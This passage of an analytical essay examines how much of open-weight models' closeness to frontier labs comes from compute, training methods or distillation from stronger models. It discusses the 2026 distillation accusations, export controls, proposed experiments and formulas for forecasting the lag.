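Developers can also distill their own models, and then any saving is a genuine improvement in method. In November 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on Qwen students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted 10 FLOP per student parameter for each token in GRPO. Distillation adds 2 FLOP per teacher parameter, because the teacher has to read every token. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, each token costs

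(10 × 1.7 + 2 × 32) ÷ (10 × 1.7) ≈ 4.8

times as much as in GRPO. The teacher's grades therefore have to be worth nearly five times as much per token to break even.

GRPO usually beat training with an outside teacher. On programming problems, a student trained with GRPO reached 46.4% after 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the same student trained with the 32-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 28.7% after more than 100 times as much compute. GRPO also did better on mathematics problems that the student had failed 32 times out of 32 and the teacher usually solved, where a teacher should help most. Students with outside teachers tended to write longer and longer answers, which used still more compute. Outside teachers beat GRPO in only one setup, in which the student made a single attempt at each mathematics problem instead of eight.

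Results were much better when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been trained with GRPO. The student then matched its teacher with a fiftieth of the compute that GRPO had needed. Counting the teacher's training, however, the developer uses 2% more compute than with GRPO alone, and the student is no better than the teacher.

The method becomes useful when a developer trains separate specialists, for example in mathematics and programming, and combines them into one student. Liu and colleagues needed 42% less compute for both stages together than for training one model on both subjects with GRPO, about a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency. The technique doesn't require help from a leading lab. DeepSeek used it for V4 and Moonshot for Kimi K3.

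These experiments provide less evidence about training on a stronger model's written answers, which is cheaper than having that model grade every attempt. The American companies complain mostly about this method.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

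The table converts the exchanges into tokens, assuming 10,000 tokens each, a figure that Ho takes from Nathan Lambert.

| Company | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | Compared with DeepSeek's own R1 distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 times |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8.5 times |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | 33 times |

The Moonshot and MiniMax totals are large for post-training. But even 130 billion tokens is less than 1% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, so the answers could not have replaced pretraining.

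DeepSeek may have gained more from its data than you would expect from the total. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers against a list of criteria for use in reinforcement learning. MiniMax mostly targeted programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

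Anthropic wrote that the three companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it published no measurement of how much their models had improved. Anthropic competes with these companies and used its findings to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. Lawfare reports that OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, and that the attack Google described involved 100,000 queries.

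The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot and MiniMax initially made no formal reply, according to iTiger's *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. In July, China's commerce ministry responded after US officials accused Moonshot of using American models to build Kimi K3. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry calls the charge baseless, says American companies distill Chinese models too, and notes that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones.

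Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Claude Fable 5 came out, which is a reasonable argument against heavy use of the latest models. But Moonshot could have used older models for months, and MiniMax's quick switch suggests that even a few weeks could be useful.

The ministry was right that borrowing goes both ways. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia, reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used answers from Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. Sequoia points out that Thinking Machines could do this legally, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid similar use of their models. Breaking those terms is not necessarily a crime, and AsiaOne notes that distillation itself is legal.

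### How the United States responded

The White House took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports on a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised to share intelligence with American labs. Kratsios also argued that companies relying on distillation might struggle as the labs got better at detecting it. In July, US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

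In September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published a joint advisory that named Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu as well as the original three companies. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek had collected answers from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They called distillation the core of how these companies build models, and wrote that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the data it had taken. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and threatened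 countermeasures if the US acted on it.

The agencies advised AI companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

The US government debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on its export blacklist over distillation. Anthropic added protections in October, including one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning.

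These defences may already be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who partly blames them for delaying Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The same article suggests that compute matters at least as much. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

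### How much of the catching up distillation explains

People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation matters, and each account suits the side it comes from. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

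In February, Lambert thought distillation probably explained a large part of how open models keep up, but expected it to matter less as developers did more reinforcement learning. In his July conversation with Florian Brand, he argued that a stronger model's answers are most useful early in post-training, when they show the student model how to approach a kind of task. Most of the later improvement, he said, comes from the student's own attempts. He thinks answers from a leading model might save a Chinese developer a few months in a particular area. Lambert builds open models himself and opposes restrictions on distillation, so he has a stake in this too.

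The technology writer Ben Thompson argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because a leading model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert and Brand reply that this would be too slow and expensive. Thinking Machines' final run, as Lambert recalls, involved 20 to 40 million attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, grading them all would mean sending a leading model

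(2 to 4 × 10⁷) × 10⁴ = 200 to 400 billion tokens

That is 1.5 to 3 times all the traffic that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover less than 1% of the attempts, but a developer could use a small number of Claude's grades to train its own cheaper grader.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student, either. Lambert says many researchers have tried to improve on OpenThoughts 3, a leading open collection of worked answers, by having stronger models write the answers. None has clearly succeeded, and the collection still relies on QwQ-32B, now an old model. Liu and colleagues similarly found that larger teachers raised the cost of training without improving the student. If that holds for larger students, losing access to the newest Claude would hurt an open developer less than the gap between the models suggests. Lambert adds in *How distillation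 is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers themselves.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that answers from leading models are a good starting point for training a model to reason but are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the end of distillation would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent companies than for large technology firms with plenty of their own data.

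Ho's estimate is high enough to matter even if these sceptics are mostly right. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet left a factor of 2.5 to 6 to explain. If distillation from leading models had made DeepSeek three times as efficient, only

(2.5 to 6) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.8 to 2

would remain, and DeepSeek would need little or no advantage in its methods. But leading labs also distill their own large models into smaller ones. If Anthropic did that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its compute figure leaves out a teacher too, and distillation gave DeepSeek less of an advantage.

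Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the gain was threefold or close to nothing. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with a leading model's answers and once with answers from an older open model. Brand doubts anyone will publish such an experiment, because the developer would have to reveal how it got the answers.

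## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

Anyone can test an open-weight model, but its scores show only the combined effect of compute, methods and borrowing. To see why, count the effect of a teacher's answers as a separate factor, T, instead of as part of A:

E = A × C × T

Different combinations of compute, methods and teacher models can produce the same scores. A developer could use 60 units of compute with standard methods and no teacher. It could get the same scores from 10 units with methods six times as efficient, or from 10 units with methods twice as efficient and a teacher that triples the effective compute.

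Comparing many models doesn't fully separate the effects of compute and algorithms, because developers with more compute also run more experiments, which help them find better methods. If, for example, ten times as much experiment compute makes a developer's methods twice as efficient, a developer with ten times as much compute for both experiments and final runs would have 10 × 2 = 20 times the effective compute. A researcher who knows only the size of the final runs would credit the whole factor of 20 to scale.

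Mertens and colleagues estimated a separate efficiency for each developer, which helps, but they assumed that it stays constant. If a company finds a better method halfway through the period, the gain looks specific to its later models. Their results also depend on which models are included. Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all their models, but 45% among models from major developers.

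### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about some observations.

| Observation | Hidden or pooled compute | Invented methods | Copied methods | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider repeats the training with the stated compute and no teacher | falls short | matches the model | matches the model | falls short |
| A leading lab adopts the open developer's methods | gains little | gains a lot | gains little | gains little |
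| The open developer loses half its compute | falls about three months further behind | falls behind, then recovers partly through new methods | falls about three months further behind | falls behind less in subjects the teacher covers |
| Leading labs keep their best models private | no change | no change | slows down if the methods stay secret too | stalls near the level of the best public model |
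| A leading lab introduces a new way of training | gap lasts until the open developer can afford it | little or no gap if the open developer has something as good | gap closes once outsiders work out the method | gap closes once outsiders collect enough answers |
| Evaluators use private, unfamiliar tasks | scores hold up | scores hold up | scores hold up | scores drop in subjects the teacher didn't cover |

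The figure of three months comes from the growth rates used earlier. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer that loses half its compute needs

ln 2 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years

to get back to where it was. Every explanation predicts some loss here, because compute is one of the factors in E whatever the others are. A developer that depends on chips may still owe its efficiency to good methods.

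Having an outsider repeat the work and checking whether the leading lab adopts open methods would together identify invention and copying, but they wouldn't distinguish hidden compute from borrowing. That would require an experiment that controls both the compute and the teacher model's answers.

### A decisive experiment

The ideal experiment would take one training recipe from an open developer and one from a leading lab, and train models with each using two different amounts of compute. A recipe means the architecture, optimizer, data and training schedule. The small runs could use 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the large ones 30 times as much, about the amount used to train Kimi K2.5. The table shows invented scores for four possible results.

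| Possible result | Open recipe, small | Open recipe, large | Lab recipe, small | Lab recipe, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only compute matters | 130 | 145 | 130 | 145 |
| Only the recipe matters | 138 | 138 | 130 | 130 |
| Both matter independently | 138 | 153 | 130 | 145 |
| The recipe's value depends on scale | 138 | 147 | 130 | 151 |

If both matter independently, the open recipe is worth 8 points at either size. Thirty times the compute is worth 15 points, so the recipe's advantage is equivalent to

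30^(8/15) ≈ 6

times the compute. An open developer with this recipe could match the lab with a sixth of its compute.

In the last row, the open recipe is 8 points ahead in the small runs and 4 points behind in the large ones, which statisticians call an interaction. The average advantage of 2 points would be misleading, because the recipe is clearly better for someone with little compute and worse for someone trying to catch the leaders. Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale-dependent improvements makes this result plausible, so testing only small models would be risky.

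Adding a third factor, with and without a teacher's answers, makes eight combinations. These scores are also invented.

| Recipe | Size | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | small | 131 | 138 |
| Open | large | 146 | 150 |
| Lab | small | 130 | 137 |
| Lab | large | 145 | 149 |

In the full table, the recipe contributes 1 point, equivalent to 1.25 times the compute, and the teacher contributes 7, equivalent to 4.9 times. Outsiders might see only the open developer's small model, trained with a teacher, and the lab's, trained without one. They would then credit the whole 8-point difference to better methods.

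The experiment could also reveal unreported compute, because the researchers would count the FLOP themselves. If the open recipe falls short of the developer's released model even with the stated compute and a teacher, the developer probably used more compute than it reported. But the experiment can't show how much compute it took to find either recipe.

For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to tune both recipes equally well at each size and score the models on private tasks. They would also need to repeat the small runs to see how much scores vary by chance. Training a model without any teacher is hard because web text since late 2022 contains many chatbot answers. Using only older text would solve that but leave both models out of date.

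At the rental prices used earlier, the four large runs would cost $40 million to $80 million and the small ones less than $3 million. Together they would cost under 2% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than money, because outsiders don't have a leading lab's recipe. A leading lab could reconstruct much of an open recipe from published papers, and may already have done so, but it has little reason to publish the results.

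### What fully open projects already make possible

Researchers can run parts of this experiment today with the fully open projects that Lambert lists, which include Pythia, OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Marin. The Pythia models come in many sizes but share training data, so they show what extra compute does when the recipe stays the same. Outsiders can search OLMo's training data for text written by other models, remove it and train again. Tülu 3, from the same institute as OLMo, is an open recipe for post-training.

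Open records also make it easier to estimate the compute used for experiments. Marin publishes its failed experiments, and Meta released the training logbook and weights of OPT, a 2022 model.

Some existing work isolates one or two factors. Wu's KataGo ablations removed methods one at a time, and NanoGPT contestants all use the same text. The experiment with old and new model designs and old and new text collections tested every combination. But these experiments were small, and none included a leading lab's current recipe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can be compared with an Alibaba model at equal compute, but the comparison can't show whether Alibaba's higher score came from its methods or from borrowing.

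Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by adding reinforcement learning to Kimi K3's base model, which comes close to changing a single factor. The lag at release fell by a month on Raschka's measure. That seems to favour the compute explanation, but Maier notes that Moonshot also reworked its training system so that extra compute would give stable returns. Moonshot announced the model in a launch post rather than a technical report, and it hasn't disclosed how many FLOP it used or whether it used a teacher model.

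### Did chip export controls lengthen the lag?

Export controls are a promising natural experiment because they change Chinese developers' access to compute for reasons unrelated to their methods. The United States introduced the main controls in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts. If compute is what limits Chinese open developers, their lag should have grown compared with that of open developers elsewhere:

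effect = change in the Chinese lag − change in the lag of other open developers

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all open developers, such as faster progress at the leading labs.

Chinese open-weight models were much further behind before mid-2024 than afterwards, and their lag started growing only after DeepSeek released R1. The export controls may have taken time to work. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls. Later rules covered the H800 too, but DeepSeek could keep using the ones it had.

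Other evidence doesn't settle the question either. The lag has grown recently, but higher spending by the leading labs could also explain that. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that the capability gap has stayed roughly constant because the overall compute gap has, but he had good data only on final training runs. Few open developers outside China are close enough to the frontier to serve as a comparison. Amazon faces no chip controls, yet its Ergo model was further behind at release than Moonshot's latest models, so a shortage of chips can't be the only reason open-weight models lag.

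A larger problem is that nobody knows how much compute the controls took away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls include no way to detect chips that arrive through third countries, or to stop developers from renting equivalent compute or combining weaker chips. As of January 2026, Chinese companies not under sanctions could still use advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

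Suppose controls cut a developer's legal supply in half, but smuggled and rented chips replace 80% of the loss. Its compute falls by only 10%, and its lag grows by

ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.04 years

or about two weeks. An observer who thinks compute has halved expects three months and wrongly concludes that compute hardly matters. Two weeks would also be impossible to detect. The five lags at release that Raschka reports have a standard deviation of 46 days. With six releases before a change and six after, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

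46 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 27 days

so only a change of about 54 days or more would stand out.

Kimi K3 shows how hard the explanations are to separate in practice. In July, Kratsios of the White House said that Moonshot had acquired servers with banned Nvidia GB300 chips, used more of these chips in Thailand, and distilled Anthropic's Fable model (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). If he is right on all counts, Kimi K3 benefited from both hidden compute and borrowing.

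Leaked documents don't reveal the total either. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal for 32 servers, though Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server holds eight chips a little over twice as fast as an H100, three months of use would provide about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 6% of the rough estimate for Kimi K3's training compute, so Moonshot must have had much more hardware.

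The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips should provide a better test. At the start of that month, Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe, which American law then allowed, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia after the US announced the rule. At the rental prices used earlier, $150 million would rent two to five times the compute that Kimi K3 may have taken.

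Kimi K4 will probably provide the first useful evidence. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that Moonshot wants to make K4 much larger than K3 and needs more chips to do so. Moonshot has been releasing major models about every six months, so K4 would normally arrive around January 2027. If compute is the main constraint, K4 should come late, be smaller than planned or fall further behind. But Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, so K4 could also be weak because Moonshot could no longer train it on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

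### What happens when labs withhold their models?

If open developers depend mainly on borrowing from other models, they should stall near the level of the best model they can query. Developers with enough compute or good methods of their own should be able to pass that level, even if better models remain private.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. scaling01's trend for Moonshot alone reaches Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score on 23 December, with a 90% range from early November to late February. However, the restricted release served as a test for only nine weeks, because Fable 5, which was about as capable, came out on 9 June.

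In mid-June the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic restored international access to the more widely used one on 1 July (*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026)). If that was Fable 5, foreign customers could use it for only about half of the 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had little time to learn from it, although it could have used older Claude models for much longer.

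These interruptions did not visibly widen the gap in hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months later, in November. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July. The real gap may be smaller, because Moonshot had deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits.

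Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on 30 November, could provide a longer test. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the pause will last until the company has better systems for detecting misuse. Existing models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, remain available, so open developers keep their current teacher models and lose only the prospect of a better one from Anthropic. OpenAI and Google can still release new models.

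It is too early for a result, and two things will make one harder to interpret. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which could shorten the lag even if open developers don't speed up. The pause came less than two weeks after the new chip rule took effect, so Chinese developers may lose access to compute and to better teacher models at about the same time.

Withholding a model also hides the true gap. In July, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up partly because the leading labs were holding back their best models, and that GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 would make the difference obvious. At first they did not on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Kimi scored 55 in October, compared with 53 for both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

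By early December, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index because new ones had come out in the meantime, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A few weeks' difference in release dates can therefore change the apparent gap several-fold, even if open developers' abilities stay the same.

Most outsiders can't test a lab's unreleased models, but some evaluators now can. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access. If they published unreleased models' scores on private tests, others could see how open-weight models compare. The strongest evidence against borrowing would be an open-weight model that clearly beats every public model on private tests.

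### What happens when a new way of training appears?

OpenAI's o1 is the best test case. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, so its outputs revealed little about how it reasoned. Open developers should have taken a long time to catch up if they mainly learn from other models' outputs, but not if they mainly copy methods, because then they needed only to work out what OpenAI had done.

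DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within four months, with perhaps a tenth of the compute, which favours copying. But DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, so it didn't need o1's reasoning for that model. Ho suggests that a breakthrough can have a "four minute mile" effect, where other developers put more effort into an idea once they know it works. However, DeepSeek may have started before OpenAI announced o1, and US agencies allege that DeepSeek was collecting answers from American models by late 2024.

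Agents are a useful contrast because customers can see most of what an agent does, including the programs it writes and the tools it uses. Open developers took less time to surpass the first strong agents after their release than they had taken to surpass o1-preview. This faster catch-up fits borrowing, since visible actions are easier to imitate. It also fits Cloutier and colleagues' view that each round of copying goes faster, and two cases are too few to distinguish these explanations.

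### Which disclosures and tests would help most

Total experiment compute would be the most useful disclosure, because it would show how much of a developer's efficiency came from its own search for better methods. MiniMax and Zhipu published enough for an estimate only because they went public. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Its future accounts may therefore allow a similar estimate if they list research compute separately.

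Developers could also disclose what share of their training data came from other models, which models, and at what stage of training they used it. The share alone would reveal little, because a few billion tokens of a strong model's answers can matter more than a much larger amount of rewritten web text. Companies accused of distillation have a reason not to disclose this, so an auditor might have to check the data confidentially.

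Scores on private tests would show how large a gap there is to explain. For DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adjusting for tuning to public tests cut the unexplained factor by more than half. AISI and CAISI already run private tests, and developers can take part without revealing any secrets.

The table ranks the options by how much they would reveal.

| Rank | Test | What it could settle | Feasibility |
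|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both recipes at two sizes, with and without a teacher | the contribution of each factor and how they interact | low: needs a leading lab's recipe |
| 2 | Disclosure of experiment compute and data sources | whether hidden compute or borrowing inflates apparent efficiency | low without a legal duty or an auditor |
| 3 | One open recipe with different teachers | how much a leading model's answers add | high technically, but needs permission |
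| 4 | Private tests of every major model | the true size of the gap | high: already under way |
| 5 | The November 2026 chip rule | whether compute limits Chinese developers | high, but the result will be hard to interpret |
| 6 | Withheld models | whether open developers stall without better teachers | moderate: needs evaluators with inside access |
| 7 | A new way of training | how quickly outsiders can copy | nobody can schedule one |

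Testing one open recipe with different teachers offers the best return for the effort. Researchers could take a fully open model with 32 billion parameters and train one copy for each teacher. With 4 billion tokens, as in DeepSeek's own distillation of R1, each copy would take

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which costs less than $3,000 at the same rental prices. The answers would cost more. Claude Opus 5.5 charges $20 per million tokens of output, going by Willison's comparison with Kimi's price, so 4 billion tokens would cost about $80,000. The researchers would also need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose terms forbid this kind of training.

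## What does each explanation predict for the future gap?

Until these tests are done, forecasters can use a simple model to work out how the lag would respond to changes in compute, methods or borrowing. In this model, R is the leading labs' training compute divided by the open developers', and e is the open developers' efficiency relative to the labs', including any gain from a teacher model. G is the factor by which the labs' effective compute grows each year.

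Open developers have e/R times as much effective compute as the labs have today. L years ago, the labs had 1/G^L of what they have today. The lag is the value of L that makes the two equal:

G^L = R ÷ e, so L = ln(R ÷ e) ÷ ln G

Anson Ho of Epoch AI puts the compute gap at about tenfold, so R = 10. For e, 4 is near the middle of the range of 2.5 to 6 that remained after comparing DeepSeek-R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For G, fivefold growth in training compute and threefold better methods give 15. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use almost the same rate. They multiply 3.57 for growth in spending, 1.4 for cheaper chips and 2.8 for better methods, which makes 14. With these values,

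L = ln 2.5 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.34 years, or 4 months

That equals the average lag Epoch AI measured for early 2026, but e is so uncertain that the match means little. If the real lag is eight months, as private tests suggest, the same R and G imply e is only 1.6.

| Scenario | R | e | G | Lag | When it would happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 15 | 4 months | |
| Open developers lose half their efficiency advantage | 10 | 2 | 15 | 7 months | labs hide their methods or block distillation |
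| Open developers have no efficiency advantage | 10 | 1 | 15 | 10 months | open developers only copy methods |
| The labs' compute lead triples | 30 | 4 | 15 | 9 months | open developers can't get chips or money |
| The labs' compute lead halves | 5 | 4 | 15 | 1 month | open developers build or pool larger clusters |
| The labs' growth slows | 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 months | spending or research progress slows for everyone |

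With G at 15, doubling R or halving e always adds three months to the lag. In the last row, open developers still have the same share of the labs' effective compute as at the start. The lag is longer only because the labs now take longer to increase their effective compute by the same factor.

### What each explanation implies

If open developers keep up because they have more compute than they seem to, the future lag depends mainly on who can buy, rent or pool chips. Pooling over the internet starts from far behind, with R at about 1,000 for the largest pooled runs at the end of 2025. If those runs have no efficiency advantage, the formula gives a lag of 31 months. This roughly matches the result for Covenant-72B, which did about as well as Llama 2, then 32 months old. Pooled runs would have to keep growing much faster than the labs' runs to affect the lag of the best open-weight models.

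If open developers invent better methods, e rises until the labs adopt them, and then G rises for everyone. If shared methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, G would be 50 and the lag would fall to under three months, even though open developers had not improved relative to the labs. Open developers would overtake the labs only if e exceeded R.

A developer that only copies methods, each one four months late, has an e of about 0.7. With a tenth of the labs' compute it would be

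ln(10 ÷ 0.7) ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1 year

behind. Copying alone therefore can't explain a four-month lag if the labs really have ten times the compute.

If open developers borrow from the labs, their lag depends on the labs' decisions. Suppose an open developer's methods only match the labs', but teacher models triple its effective compute. It would lag by about five months, or ten if it lost every teacher. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the best open-weight models can also serve as teachers.

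Scale-dependent improvements break the model, because e is then no longer a single number. Suppose everyone adopts a method whose compute-equivalent gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The labs, with ten times the compute, gain twice as much from it as open developers do. Their effective compute also grows faster, by another factor of 1.6 a year, so the lag becomes

ln(10 × 2 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(15 × 1.6) ≈ 6 months

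instead of four. If the method works only in runs larger than any open developer can afford, the labs get the whole gain.

The formula also fails after a sudden advance such as OpenAI's o1. Open developers who are four months behind can spend the next four months matching the labs' older models, so the lag stays at four months during that time. It then grows by a day every day until open developers work out the new method.

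### How a steady lag can hide a widening gap

A four-month lag means that open models lack whatever the labs achieved in the last four months, and the labs now achieve more in that time. METR tracks this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. In a January update, METR (2026) noted that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A model four months ahead could therefore handle tasks

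2^(4/7) ≈ 1.5

times as long. By November, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The same four months then meant tasks

2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.2

times as long.

The difference in hours grew much more. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, so a model four months behind would have managed 40 minutes, about 20 minutes less. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. A model four months behind would have managed about 12.5 hours, a difference of more than 14 hours.

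If the lag stays the same while the labs speed up, open developers are also falling further behind in effective compute. If the labs' capabilities start improving twice as fast, G rises from 15 to 15², or 225. A four-month lag then corresponds to an R ÷ e of about 6, up from 2.5.

Mozilla fitted METR's earlier data separately for open and closed models and found that open models lagged by 4.4 months and that closed models' time horizon was 1.74 times as long. The time horizon doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and forecasts based on trends in the lag have been wrong before.

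In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated open models' shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to zero. On 3 December, Raschka put the lag at 93 days on a related index. Dborin's average over 18 benchmarks had been a better guide, because it showed a flat lag of just under five months.

### Do cheaply trained models eventually catch up?

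Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson asked what happens if one developer keeps increasing its spending and another never does. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, so the second developer's effective compute grows

1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9

times a year, and the first developer's grows 14 times a year. They call models from the second developer "meek". Their main example is a meek developer that always spends $1,000 per training run.

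They used the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, with C for compute and L for loss:

L = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The higher-spending developer's model pulls ahead at first. But the loss can't fall below 1.7, so each further reduction takes much more compute, and the meek model eventually narrows the gap. The table shows the difference in loss if both models start with 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Years | Big spender's budget | Difference in loss |
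|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

After ten years, the big spender pays about 340,000 times as much for less than half the peak advantage. The 20-year row would require a $110 trillion training run, which no company could afford. The timing of the peak also depends heavily on the scaling law. With the exponent OpenAI's researchers found in 2020, the advantage peaks only after nine or ten years.

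The evidence from actual models was mixed. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, scores on the MMLU-Pro exam converged quickly. When they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap in scores seemed constant or growing. They were also unsure whether their argument covers models that learn new skills by reinforcement learning, since the scaling law describes only how well a model imitates existing text.

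A small difference in loss can also matter a great deal. In the follow-up paper, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which shares three authors with the first, show that the answer depends on how you measure capability. Consider two models that carry out tasks in many steps, and a task that fails if any step fails. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about

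0.69 ÷ ε

steps. Now suppose both models halve their error rates.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per step, before | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Success per step, after | 99.5% | 99.95% | 0.45 points |
| Task length, before | 69 steps | 690 steps | 621 steps |
| Task length, after | 138 steps | 1,380 steps | 1,242 steps |

The gap between the models has narrowed in accuracy but widened in the length of task they can finish. A programmer who checks an agent's work every hour cares mostly about accuracy and will notice less and less difference between the models, but one who wants to leave an agent alone for a week will keep preferring the stronger model.

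Fogelson and colleagues prove that two developers' scores on any measure with a ceiling, including every benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, converge as long as both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially, even if one's grows much faster. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so it no longer matters much who has the bigger computer against human opponents, though extra strength still counts when engines play each other.

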